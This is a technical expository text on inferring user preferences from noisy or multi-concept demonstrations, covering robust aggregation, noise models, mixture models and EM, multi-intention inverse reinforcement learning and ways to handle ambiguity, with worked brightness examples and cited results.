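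The geometric median beat the centroid by at most about one point, which is very little for a rule with a breakdown point near one half. But the breakdown point describes resistance to errors of unlimited size, and a mislabelled picture introduces only a limited error. Five pictures in a large embedding also tend to be about equally far from one another. If the distances are exactly equal, the geometric median and the centroid coincide, as in the example with three embeddings.

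The learned weighting comes from a small transformer that compares all the examples before combining them. With two wrong pictures, the centroid of all the pictures was 11 points less accurate than the centroid of only the correct ones, and the transformer recovered nearly half of that loss. It learned to do this from training sets with deliberate errors. When the researchers trained it only on clean sets, its accuracy with two wrong pictures fell to 52.9%, not much above the geometric median's.

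Wrong pictures did more damage when they came from the same class than when they came from different ones. The researchers assume that the correct pictures outnumber the wrong ones from any single other class, which is slightly weaker than requiring a majority. Two correct pictures out of five can be enough if the three wrong ones come from different classes, although even the learned weighting reached only 42.6% in that test.

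Information from outside the examples can help more than a better way of averaging them. *Memory-Modular Classification* (2025) describes a system that collects pictures and text about each class from the web and averages only the pictures that best match the text. With 20% of the items mislabelled, these averages were about as accurate as those made from clean data, while averages of randomly chosen items became less accurate.

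### When there is no majority

For the photographs with brightness 0, 2, 8 and 10, every candidate with brightness from 1 to 9 has a median distance of 4, so the rule ranks them all equally.

The tie depends on a convention. With an even number of values, the median is usually the average of the middle two. Some programs return the lower of the two, which would give 1 for the candidate at 1 and 3 for the candidate at 5, favouring the dark picture. Returning the upper one would give 7 and 5, favouring the picture in the middle. A designer's choice of software library could therefore accidentally determine which picture the system infers the user wants.

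Robust rules assume that most of the demonstrations are right, but neither of two equal groups is a majority. A fifth photograph would create a majority. If its brightness were 9, the median distance would be 1 for a candidate at 9 and 7 for a candidate at 1. The rule would then treat the dark pictures as errors, even though the user may only have added one more example of a look they like.

### Modelling how people make mistakes

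Another approach is to describe how a person with a given preference would produce demonstrations, mistakes included. A common model assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always:

$$P(\text{option})\propto e^{\text{value}/T}.$$

The person nearly always picks the best option when $T$ is close to zero, and picks almost at random when $T$ is very large. If one of two options is better by 2, someone with $T=1$ picks it 88% of the time, and someone with $T=5$ does so 60% of the time.

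In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) treat $T$ as a measure of expertise and infer it together with the person's preferences. They simulated people who steered a robot across a grid with zones to avoid, preferred roads and other restrictions. After 20 runs, joint inference recovered the preferences more accurately than a method that assumed the wrong level of expertise, and it worked best when the simulated people were fairly skilled. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because the wrong level always came from a different expertise group, and a designer's guess would often be closer.

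Knowing that a user is careless doesn't necessarily protect the system from one large mistake. Suppose a user prefers either darker or brighter pictures, and the value of a picture changes by 1 for each step of brightness. Three times, they choose the darker of two pictures that differ by 1. Once, they choose the brighter of two that differ by 4. The odds in favour of "prefers darker" are then

$$e^{(1+1+1-4)/T}=e^{-1/T},$$

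which is below 1 for every $T$. One large mistake outweighs three small correct choices. A higher $T$ only makes the system less sure of the wrong answer, because the model treats large mistakes as much rarer than small ones.

Allowing for a fixed chance of a random choice limits this effect. If $T=1$ and the user also picks at random 15% of the time, the odds become 1.2 to 1 in favour of "prefers darker".

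### Different reliability for different features

A user can be careful about one feature of a demonstration and careless about another. Merker and colleagues model this with a separate reliability for each feature, and their method uses the spread of the demonstrations to find the neglected features. It first simulates demonstrators who pursue a feature and others who ignore it, to estimate how much the feature varies in each case. It then finds the set of features the user most likely neglected, names them, and prompts the user for demonstrations that attend to them. When fitting the reward, it gives the first demonstrations little weight on the neglected features and uses the new ones mainly for those features.

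The method is meant to detect a feature the user neglected across the demonstrations, but a single faulty demonstration can also trigger a detection. For example, three pictures with brightness 0, 1 and 2 have a variance of 1, which rises to about 21 when we add a picture with brightness 10. The system might then ask about brightness, and the new demonstrations could correct the error even though the user hadn't neglected any feature.

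In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup past a laptop and a person. The robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then received up to five more. Asking about the features the method had identified generally led to a better reward than asking about random ones, and did almost as well as asking about the features that were actually neglected. The simulated people followed the method's own model of attention, so the test favoured the method.

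Merker and colleagues also tested a real robot that asked 12 people for new demonstrations. The robot either gave no guidance, first showed what it had learned so far, or first named the feature it was uncertain about. With the range of possible rewards scaled to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It worsened by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed what it had learned.

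Most of the benefit seems to come from the weighting. Only the demonstrations given after the robot named a feature received special weights, because only those demonstrations were known to be about a particular feature. Without those weights, the reward in this condition got worse by 0.017, about as much as in the others. When all three conditions used the weights, the remaining differences weren't statistically significant.

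Two other predictions failed. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce the effort people reported, and only five of the 12 participants preferred it, while another five preferred seeing the robot's behaviour. Participants were also told to care about all four features, and the feature named was always the one they had neglected. The study therefore didn't test whether the method can find the right feature with real people, or whether it can tell neglect from indifference.

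### Keeping the demonstrations that predict the others

A system with many demonstrations can look for the ones that agree. Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *JEDI*, published in October 2026, do this for a robot that carries out a new task by consulting demonstrations, without further training. JEDI first learns to use one demonstration to predict what the camera will see at the next important moment of another attempt, such as when the gripper closes. To choose from a bank of demonstrations, it measures how badly each demonstration $i$ predicts every other demonstration $j$, and computes

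$$S_i=\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}\,e_{i\to j},$$

where $e_{i\to j}$ is the prediction error. The weight $w_{ij}$ is larger when $j$ starts from a scene like the robot's current one. JEDI keeps the demonstrations with the lowest scores.

If we use distance as the prediction error and weight the other photographs equally, each photograph's score is its average distance from the others. The photographs at 0, 1, 2 and 10 score 4.33, 3.67, 3.67 and 9, so the system removes the mistaken one, at 10, first. The paper states that this score assumes most of the bank shows the intended configuration of goal, objects and scene. If the photographs are at 0, 2, 8 and 10, those at 2 and 8 score lowest, so the system would keep one dark picture and one bright one.

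The table gives success rates in simulation when the robot uses eight demonstrations from a bank of 50. In the last column, the bank also contains 16 demonstrations of other tasks.

| How the system chooses eight | Similar layouts | Varied layouts | 16 wrong ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 80.2% | 55.1% | 66.9% |
| Most similar first image, better of two encoders | 84.8% | 66.0% | 79.1% |
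| Closest to the centroid | 81.4% | 55.3% | 74.2% |
| Best predictors, equal weights | 78.2% | 60.0% | 77.9% |
| Best predictors, JEDI's weights | 85.5% | 74.0% | 82.7% |

The wrong demonstrations lowered performance by 13.3 points with random choice, 7.2 with the centroid method and 2.8 with JEDI. With equal weights the drop was only 0.3, so agreement with the rest of the bank is a very good way to remove them. But when the layouts were similar and the bank had no wrong demonstrations, the robot did slightly worse with equal weights than with random choice. With varied layouts, equal weights did better than random choice but 14 points worse than JEDI's weights. The demonstrations that agree best with the whole bank aren't always the most useful for the scene in front of the robot. The wrong demonstrations showed different tasks, which are probably easier to detect than a flawed attempt at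 the right task.

In three tasks, a real robot received eight human demonstrations that disagreed about the goal. Success meant reaching the goal that most of them showed, which the robot did in 10 of 15 trials. These trials tested the trained robot rather than the selection rule, because the robot used all eight demonstrations. In a follow-up on one of the tasks, it succeeded in 5 of 10 trials with the demonstrations and 4 of 10 with only the written instruction, so the demonstrations may have contributed little there.

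Liang, He and colleagues warn that a robot that follows demonstrations will also follow wrong or harmful ones. The more faithfully it follows them, the more important it is to choose them well. When they showed JEDI a single demonstration of a different goal and gave no instruction, it reached that goal 74.9% of the time, compared with 34.1% for a version trained only to copy actions.

Finding the faulty demonstrations also doesn't guarantee better behaviour. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, tested seven ways to filter demonstrations for a simulated robot that carries an object to a goal. In 40% of the demonstrations, the gripper let go too early. The robot succeeded 36.0% of the time after training on all the demonstrations and 62.7% after training on only the good ones. Filtering by distance to the nearest other demonstrations raised success to 48.0%. A filter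 that compared each demonstration with the whole set detected the errors nearly as well, but raised success to only 37.3%. The simulator was simple and Bedi ran each test only three times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### A mistake or a rare second intention?

All these methods for removing outliers have to assume that an outlier is a mistake. Two users might both upload pictures with brightness 0, 1, 2 and 10. One uploaded the last picture by accident. The other mostly likes dark pictures but sometimes wants a very bright one. The system should reject a new picture with brightness 9 for the first user and accept it for the second. But both users gave the same four demonstrations, so any rule that uses only distances gives the new picture the same score for both.

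A probabilistic model needs outside information to tell a mistake from an example of a second look the user intends. Suppose 5% of demonstrations are mistakes, and 20% of users have a second look that supplies a quarter of their examples. If exactly one of four pictures is an outlier, and we ignore mistakes by users with two looks, the chance that the outlier is a mistake is about 62%. If only 2% of demonstrations are mistakes, the chance falls to 42%. The system could estimate these rates from many earlier users, but not from the brightness values of four pictures.

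Some robotics systems handle outliers explicitly. *DISEIL* (2026) groups a robot's failures to decide which kind of demonstration to request next, with a constraint that prevents a single unusual failure from determining the request. This is sensible when demonstrations are hard to collect, but the robot may not get help with a rare problem. The monitoring system in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) first flags anything that differs too much from the demonstrations. A vision-language model then assesses whether the difference threatens the task, using knowledge that the distances don't contain.

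A fifth photograph near 10 would make it more likely that the user wants two different looks, since accidental clicks rarely land in the same place twice. But if the first bright photograph came from a folder that the user had labelled "dark" by mistake, the fifth could have come from that folder too.

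## Demonstrations that come from several concepts

Suppose the user who edited the photographs with brightness 0, 2, 8 and 10 made no mistakes and likes two looks, one dark and one bright. A *mixture model* describes this case. It assumes that each demonstration comes from one of $K$ concepts, and that the user hasn't recorded which. If concept $j$ has a centre $c_j$ and supplies a share $\rho_j$ of the demonstrations, and Gaussian scatter has a width $s$, the density of demonstration $g_i$ is

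$$p(g_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\rho_j\,\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(g_i-c_j)^2/2s^2}.$$

With $K=1$, the mixture model ranks candidates in the same order as the centroid rule. With one concept centred on each demonstration, it is the average of bumps that underlies the soft minimum. For values of $K$ in between, the model averages the demonstrations within each concept, which reduces the effect of their accidental features, and treats the concepts as alternatives, as FALCON does with single examples. A mixture model gives a small second group of demonstrations a small weight, whereas robust averages and JEDI's selection rule would treat that group as errors.

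The formula is the same whether the pictures in a folder come from one user with two looks in mind or from two users with one look each.

### Finding the groups and the centres together

We could sort the photographs into groups if we knew each group's centre, but finding the centre means averaging the photographs in that group. *Expectation-maximization*, or EM, starts with a guess and alternates between sorting the photographs and averaging each group.

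1. For each photograph, calculate the probability $r_{ij}$ that it came from concept $j$, using the current centres and shares.
2. Move each centre to the average of all the photographs, weighted by these probabilities, and set each share to the average probability:

$$c_j=\frac{\sum_i r_{ij}\,g_i}{\sum_i r_{ij}},\qquad \rho_j=\frac1k\sum_i r_{ij}.$$

A round never makes the demonstrations less likely under the model, so the algorithm can stop when the centres stop moving. The table starts with centres at 4 and 6, equal shares and a fixed width of 2. The last four columns give the probability that each photograph belongs to the darker concept.

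| Round | Centres | Photo at 0 | Photo at 2 | Photo at 8 | Photo at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 6 | 92% | 82% | 18% | 8% |
| 2 | 1.93 and 8.07 | >99.9% | 99.0% | 1.0% | <0.1% |
| 3 | 1.03 and 8.97 | >99.9% | 99.7% | 0.3% | <0.1% |

The centres settle at about 1.01 and 8.99. A candidate with brightness 1 then has about 3.7 times the density of one with brightness 5.

This result depends on the starting centres and the width. If both centres start at 5, every photograph is equally likely to belong to either concept, so the centres never separate. Centres that start at 4 and 6 meet at 5 if the width is above 4.1, the standard deviation of the four photographs. The algorithm can estimate the width, and here it would settle on 1. But if each concept has its own width, a centre can land on a single photograph and its width can shrink towards zero, which raises the density there without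 limit. Programs usually prevent this by setting a minimum width.

Like a full average over the demonstrations, the density favours whichever concept has more of them. To judge whether the user would accept a candidate, it makes more sense to ignore each concept's share of the demonstrations and measure how well the candidate matches the concept it fits best.

### How many concepts?

Adding concepts nearly always improves the fit, so a system needs a penalty for each addition. One standard penalty, the *Bayesian information criterion*, divides the likelihood of the best fit by $k^{p/2}$, where $k$ is the number of demonstrations and $p$ is the number of fitted quantities. One look has $p = 2$ (a centre and a width), two looks with the same width have $p = 4$ (two centres, a width and the share of demonstrations that come from the first look), and "any brightness from 0 to 10" has $p = 0$.

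| Explanation | Fitted quantities | Relative likelihood | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any brightness | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One look | 2 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Two looks | 4 | 2.14 | 0.13 |

Two looks beat one look by 4.5 to 1, but "any brightness" beats two looks by 7.5 to 1. A clustering program that compares only numbers of Gaussian clusters would report two looks, because it doesn't consider "any brightness". If the user kept adding photographs in the same pattern, it would take about 40 before two looks beat "any brightness" by this criterion, partly because a Gaussian centred on 1 has some of its probability below 0, where no photograph can be.

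The criterion is also an approximation for large samples, and four photographs is a small sample. It fails completely if we allow four concepts, because the width can then shrink to zero and make the likelihood infinite.

A *Dirichlet process* avoids fixing the number of concepts in advance. It assumes that a demonstration joins an existing concept with a probability proportional to the number of demonstrations already there, or starts a new concept with a probability proportional to a setting $\alpha$:

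$$P(\text{join } j)=\frac{n_j}{k-1+\alpha},\qquad P(\text{new})=\frac{\alpha}{k-1+\alpha}.$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of other demonstrations in concept $j$, and $k-1$ is the total number of other demonstrations. With $\alpha=1$, the fourth photograph starts a new concept with probability 1/4, and the hundredth with probability 1/100. The system then combines this prior with how well the demonstration fits each concept.

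Before we consider the brightness values, a single group of all four photographs is $6/\alpha$ times as probable as the pairs {0, 2} and {8, 10}. The table gives the odds in favour of the two pairs after we include those values, assuming that centres vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 5.

| Width of a look | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52 to 1 | 104 to 1 | 208 to 1 |
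| 3 | 0.9 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 3.6 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The assumed width matters much more than $\alpha$. A designer will find two looks if they assume that users edit fairly precisely, but only one if they assume that users edit carelessly. We can't settle this from the four photographs, because we can measure how far a user typically misses only after deciding which photographs share a target.

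### Clusters in image search

Search engine users supply more examples than this because they can mark good results in every round. *Relevance feedback using adaptive clustering for image similarity retrieval* describes a method that divides the marked pictures into clusters, merges clusters where appropriate, and accepts pictures near any of them. Its recall was about 35% better and its precision about 31% better than those of query point movement, which includes Rocchio's method. The gains over query expansion were about 22% and 20%, and query expansion also searches from several representative points, so having more than one query point doesn't explain the whole improvement.

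### Several intentions behind behaviour

Recordings of behaviour are harder to cluster, because two drivers can take different routes for the same reason or the same route for different reasons. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver who goes to the store safely one day and rushes to a meeting the next. Its method replaces each centre in the mixture model with a reward function and groups recordings by the reward function that best explains them.

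The same EM steps apply here. The first step calculates the probability that a recording belongs to each intention, which is proportional to the intention's share multiplied by the probability of each recorded action under that intention. Suppose a hurried driver overtakes at 80% of opportunities and a cautious one at 20%. If a recording shows three overtakes in four opportunities and the shares are equal, the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of the hurried driver. The second step fits a new reward function to each intention, using all the recordings weighted by these probabilities.

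When a new recording arrives, the system calculates the probability of each intention and averages their reward functions, weighted by those probabilities. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues show that acting on this average gives the highest expected reward. But as with the possible goals on either side of the vase, the average can be highest at a compromise that isn't the best choice under either intention. Choosing the compromise is reasonable if it really is nearly as good for either driver, but the system has inferred how good it is from behaviour and may be wrong.

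The designer also has to choose the number of intentions. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, avoid this by giving each demonstration its own reward function and linking the functions through a shared prior, but each function then has only one demonstration to support it. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a path across a small grid that happens to avoid some puddles. The path might simply be one of many shortest paths, but the reward that makes it most likely penalizes puddles. When a cluster contains only one demonstration, accidental features of that demonstration can be mistaken for intentions in the same way.

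*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses a Dirichlet process to decide how many reward functions are behind the demonstrations. Choi and Kim tested the method on simulated drivers with three different reward functions on a three-lane highway. The error in the table is the value a driver would lose, according to their true reward, if the car followed the learned reward instead.

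| Method | Average error | Intentions found |
|---|---|---|
| A separate reward for every recording | 0.52 | |
| EM, at most 3 intentions | 4.53 | 2.2 |
| EM, at most 6 intentions | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior | 0.35 | 3.3 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior | 0.36 | 3.1 |

EM did worst when the researchers gave it the correct number of intentions as its maximum. It found only 2.2 intentions on average, so it often combined drivers who wanted different things, and its error was nearly nine times as high as with no grouping. Correct grouping reduced the error by about a third. A designer therefore risks more error by merging two intentions than by keeping two recordings of the same intention separate.

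In a separate test on a small grid, EM gave unstable results, which Choi and Kim attribute to its tendency to settle on a poor solution near its starting point. In *LiMIIRL*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) address this by first clustering the demonstrations by their features and then starting EM from those clusters. This should help when different intentions produce visibly different behaviour. When they don't, the starting clusters have the same weakness as any distance between features.

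In the grid test, clustering did better than fitting each recording separately only as the number of recordings per intention grew. With few recordings, neither EM nor the Dirichlet process grouped them well, and both did about as well as separate fitting.

Choi and Kim's reward functions are weighted sums of features that the designer supplies. In *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021) use a neural network instead. One part of the network computes features that all the intentions share, and each intention has its own weights on those features. When the system revisits a recording, it can assign the recording to an existing intention or to a new one, and it deletes intentions left with no recordings.

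In two of the three simulated worlds, each grid cell was one of three types. An intention assigned the rewards +5, 0 and −10 to the three types in some order, so there were six possible intentions. The new method had lower errors than both EM and Choi and Kim's method, especially when the reward depended on features in a nonlinear way. Fixing the number of intentions at two or five made imitation worse when the true number was different. With three true intentions, the best values of $\alpha$ were between 0.5 and 1, while lower values produced too few intentions and higher values too many.

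The tests of the number of intentions used 16 demonstrations per intention, or 48 for three intentions. Few users would supply that many. The intentions were also opposed, since a cell worth +5 under one could be worth −10 under another. A person who likes two similar styles of email would be harder to model.

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) groups 53 demonstrations from real students using a tutoring system by their hidden reward functions. The resulting policies were better than several apprenticeship learning and reinforcement learning methods at predicting how students chose to work through problems.

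Islam also questions Choi and Kim's explicit assumption that the reward stays the same throughout a recording. A second method divides each recording into stretches and allows the reward to change between them. It outperformed the comparison methods on one educational and three clinical datasets. In another experiment, adding imperfect demonstrations without ranking them by quality made performance worse. This is a risk for any mixture model, because several careless demonstrations can look like a separate intention.

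### Separating users is not enough

Systems often know which user supplied each example. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, use this information to learn from many people's choices between pairs of items. Each user $i$ has an ideal point that is a weighted average of $K$ prototypes $p_1,\dots,p_K$ shared by everyone:

$$a^{(i)}=\sum_{j=1}^{K}w_j^{(i)}p_j,\qquad w_j^{(i)}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_j^{(i)}=1.$$

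For a new user, the system keeps the prototypes fixed and learns only the $K$ weights, which takes far fewer choices than learning a whole reward model. The system predicts that the user prefers the item closer to $a^{(i)}$ in a learned embedding.

Although Chen and colleagues call this a mixture, it doesn't allow one person to have two concepts. Suppose the prototypes are at brightness 1 and 9. A user who wants a dark picture three times in four and a bright one otherwise might get weights of 0.75 and 0.25, which put their ideal point at 3, a brightness they never want. In principle, the learned embedding could place dark and bright pictures close together, so that one ideal point was near both. But all users share the embedding, so it could then no longer separate people who like only dark pictures from people who like only bright ones.

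In a second version of PAL, the ideal point depends on the prompt. It can represent someone who wants dark pictures of nightclubs and bright ones of beaches, but not someone who likes both dark and bright pictures of the same subject.

To test PAL on users with different tastes, Chen and colleagues added colour filters to images from a large set of real choices and simulated two groups that preferred different filters. PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly at the strongest setting, compared with 75.4% for a model with one shared preference. On real choices between summaries, adding prototypes barely changed accuracy, which was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten.

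Chen and colleagues suggest that the real datasets contain little disagreement because their labellers followed strict instructions. In the original image set's training data, people who judged the same pair agreed about 94% of the time. The weak result therefore doesn't show that people's tastes are alike. In simulations, using several prototypes could also reduce accuracy when each user had made too few choices.

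### When more data can't separate the groups

With enough demonstrations, the positions of points in an embedding can reveal the centres of a Gaussian mixture. Comparisons contain less information, and sometimes no number of them is enough. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for people who rank a language model's responses. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer rankings. The model fills a ranking from the top down, choosing each item from those that remain, with higher-scoring items more likely to be chosen.

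Suppose half of a group of readers rank four drafts A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. In a second group, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. If each reader ranks only two or three of the drafts, the two groups give identical results. In both, A ranks above B half the time, C ranks above D half the time, and A and B always rank above C and D. Rankings of all four drafts would show whether the readers who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. Several short rankings from the same reader would also help, but only if the system knew they came from one person.

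More generally, if there are $k$ types of reader and each ranking contains at most $2k-1$ items, two different mixtures can produce exactly the same rankings. So pairs can be insufficient even for two types. In a synthetic test with pairs, assignments to three or four types were no better than random guessing, but longer rankings made it possible to recover the types.

The proposed remedy lengthens each ranking without asking people for more work. A language model generates additional responses, and the system places them below the ones people have ranked. In a check on one dataset, over 81% of the generated responses scored below the existing ones. DITTO makes a similar assumption when it ranks a user's own texts above machine-written ones.

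The table gives results on two datasets, one with rankings of four responses by four criteria and the other with pairwise choices for 12 demographic profiles. Grouping accuracy is the share of rankings assigned to the correct criterion or profile, and prediction accuracy is the share of pairs that the model orders correctly.

| Method | Criteria: grouping | Criteria: prediction | Profiles: grouping | Profiles: prediction |
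|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared ranking model | | 58–63% | | 57–58% |
| Mixtures learned from pairs | 27% | 58–61% | 18–20% | 50–53% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 75.0% | 57.1% | 76.4% |

With four criteria, random grouping would be right about 25% of the time, so the mixtures learned from pairs had barely separated the criteria. On the profiles, these mixtures also predicted choices less accurately than a single model did, even though the profiles had different preferences. As in the highway test, separating the demonstrations badly gave worse results than not separating them.

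Both the generated responses and the mixture of ranking models contribute to MoPLEx's advantage. On the first dataset, prediction accuracy fell to 70.7% without the generated responses and to 65.5% with a single ranking model. Li and colleagues used only cases in which the four criteria gave different rankings, and set the number of groups to the true number, so the gains would probably be smaller on ordinary data.

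### Commit, offer several answers or ask

When the demonstrations support several explanations, a system can commit to one, as Rational Inverse Reasoning does by acting on the most probable program. A robot that has to put a cup somewhere may have to commit this way, but a system that suggests pictures or drafts can offer options that fit different explanations.

In the earlier mix of users, 30% accept any brightness, 50% like pictures near either 1 or 9, and 20% want something near 5. A single picture with brightness 1 satisfies 80% of them. Adding a picture at 9 doesn't help, because everyone who accepts it already accepts the one at 1. Adding a picture at 5 instead raises the share to 100%, although only half of the users would accept it by itself. A system should therefore choose its answers as a set, because the two candidates with the highest individual scores may satisfy the same people.

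Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove how much a second answer can help when demonstrations are imperfect. They score a set of answers by its best one. To fall short of the demonstrator by at most $\varepsilon$, a system needs a number of demonstrations that grows, in the worst case, as $1/\varepsilon^2$ with one answer and as $1/\varepsilon$ with two or more. If $\varepsilon=0.01$, these terms are 10,000 and 100, although the actual numbers also depend on other factors.

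The simplest example has two possible answers, $a$ and $b$, only one of which is right. The demonstrator gives the right one slightly more than half the time, say 52%. A system that returns both answers includes the right one immediately, while a system that returns only one needs thousands of demonstrations to tell reliably which is more common.

This resembles a user who has two looks and wants only one of them today. The demonstrations of the other look were right when the user made them but are wrong for the current request. If every demonstration is right for the current request, a single answer also needs only on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ demonstrations, so adding a second answer doesn't bring this gain.

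Allowing more than two answers can help further. Suppose the system knows that the user's reward is one of $N$ possible functions. With two answers, the part of the requirement that depends on $N$ grows as $\log N$. With $m$ answers, this part falls in proportion to $1/\log m$, so it halves when going from two answers to four, and halves again at 16. The benefit of going beyond two answers can disappear if the same set of answers has to do well under all $N$ functions at once.

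These results assume that someone can recognize the best answer. A user can do that by looking at three drafts, but a robot that has to act once can't try three answers and keep the best one.

The remaining option is to ask the user which concept they meant. *Automatic Query Image Disambiguation for Content-Based Image Retrieval* (Barz and Denzler, 2018) does this for a search that starts from one picture. A user who searches with a photograph of a baby's hand might want babies, hands or portraits. The system finds the 200 nearest pictures and groups them by their direction from the query in the embedding. It shows the user ten pictures from each of at most ten groups, and the user picks the group they meant.

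The system then ranks the whole database again. If $\delta(x)$ is a picture's distance from the query and $\sigma(x)$ is the cosine similarity between its direction and that of the chosen group, the new distance is

$$\delta(x)-\beta\,\sigma(x),$$

where $\beta$ is the largest distance in the database. Pictures in the chosen direction move closer, those in the opposite direction move away, and those at right angles stay where they are. Relevant pictures that weren't among the first 200 can therefore still move up.

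Barz and Denzler tested the method with 25,002 simulated searches, each with one intended topic, on photographs from Flickr. Average precision rose by a relative 23%. They describe this in the abstract as the gain over a search without clusters, but in the results section as the gain over CLUE, an older clustering method. The simulated users always picked the group whose preview contained the highest number of relevant pictures, and real users would sometimes choose worse.

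Letting users choose several groups made the results slightly worse. Barz and Denzler suggest that the system shouldn't have treated all the chosen groups as equally relevant. The simulated users in this test could also choose no group, which left the ranking unchanged and may explain part of the difference. Each search had only one topic, so the result doesn't show how the method would work for someone who wants two.

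For the four photographs, the system could first show a picture with brightness 5 and ask whether it is acceptable. If the user says no, they like two looks. If they say yes, a second question about a picture with brightness 1 shows whether they accept any brightness or want something near 5. With the shares of users above, this takes 1.5 questions on average, compared with 1.8 if the system asks about the dark picture first. "Do you want dark pictures or bright ones?" would be a poor question because it assumes that the user has to choose, and a user who accepts any brightness could give either answer.
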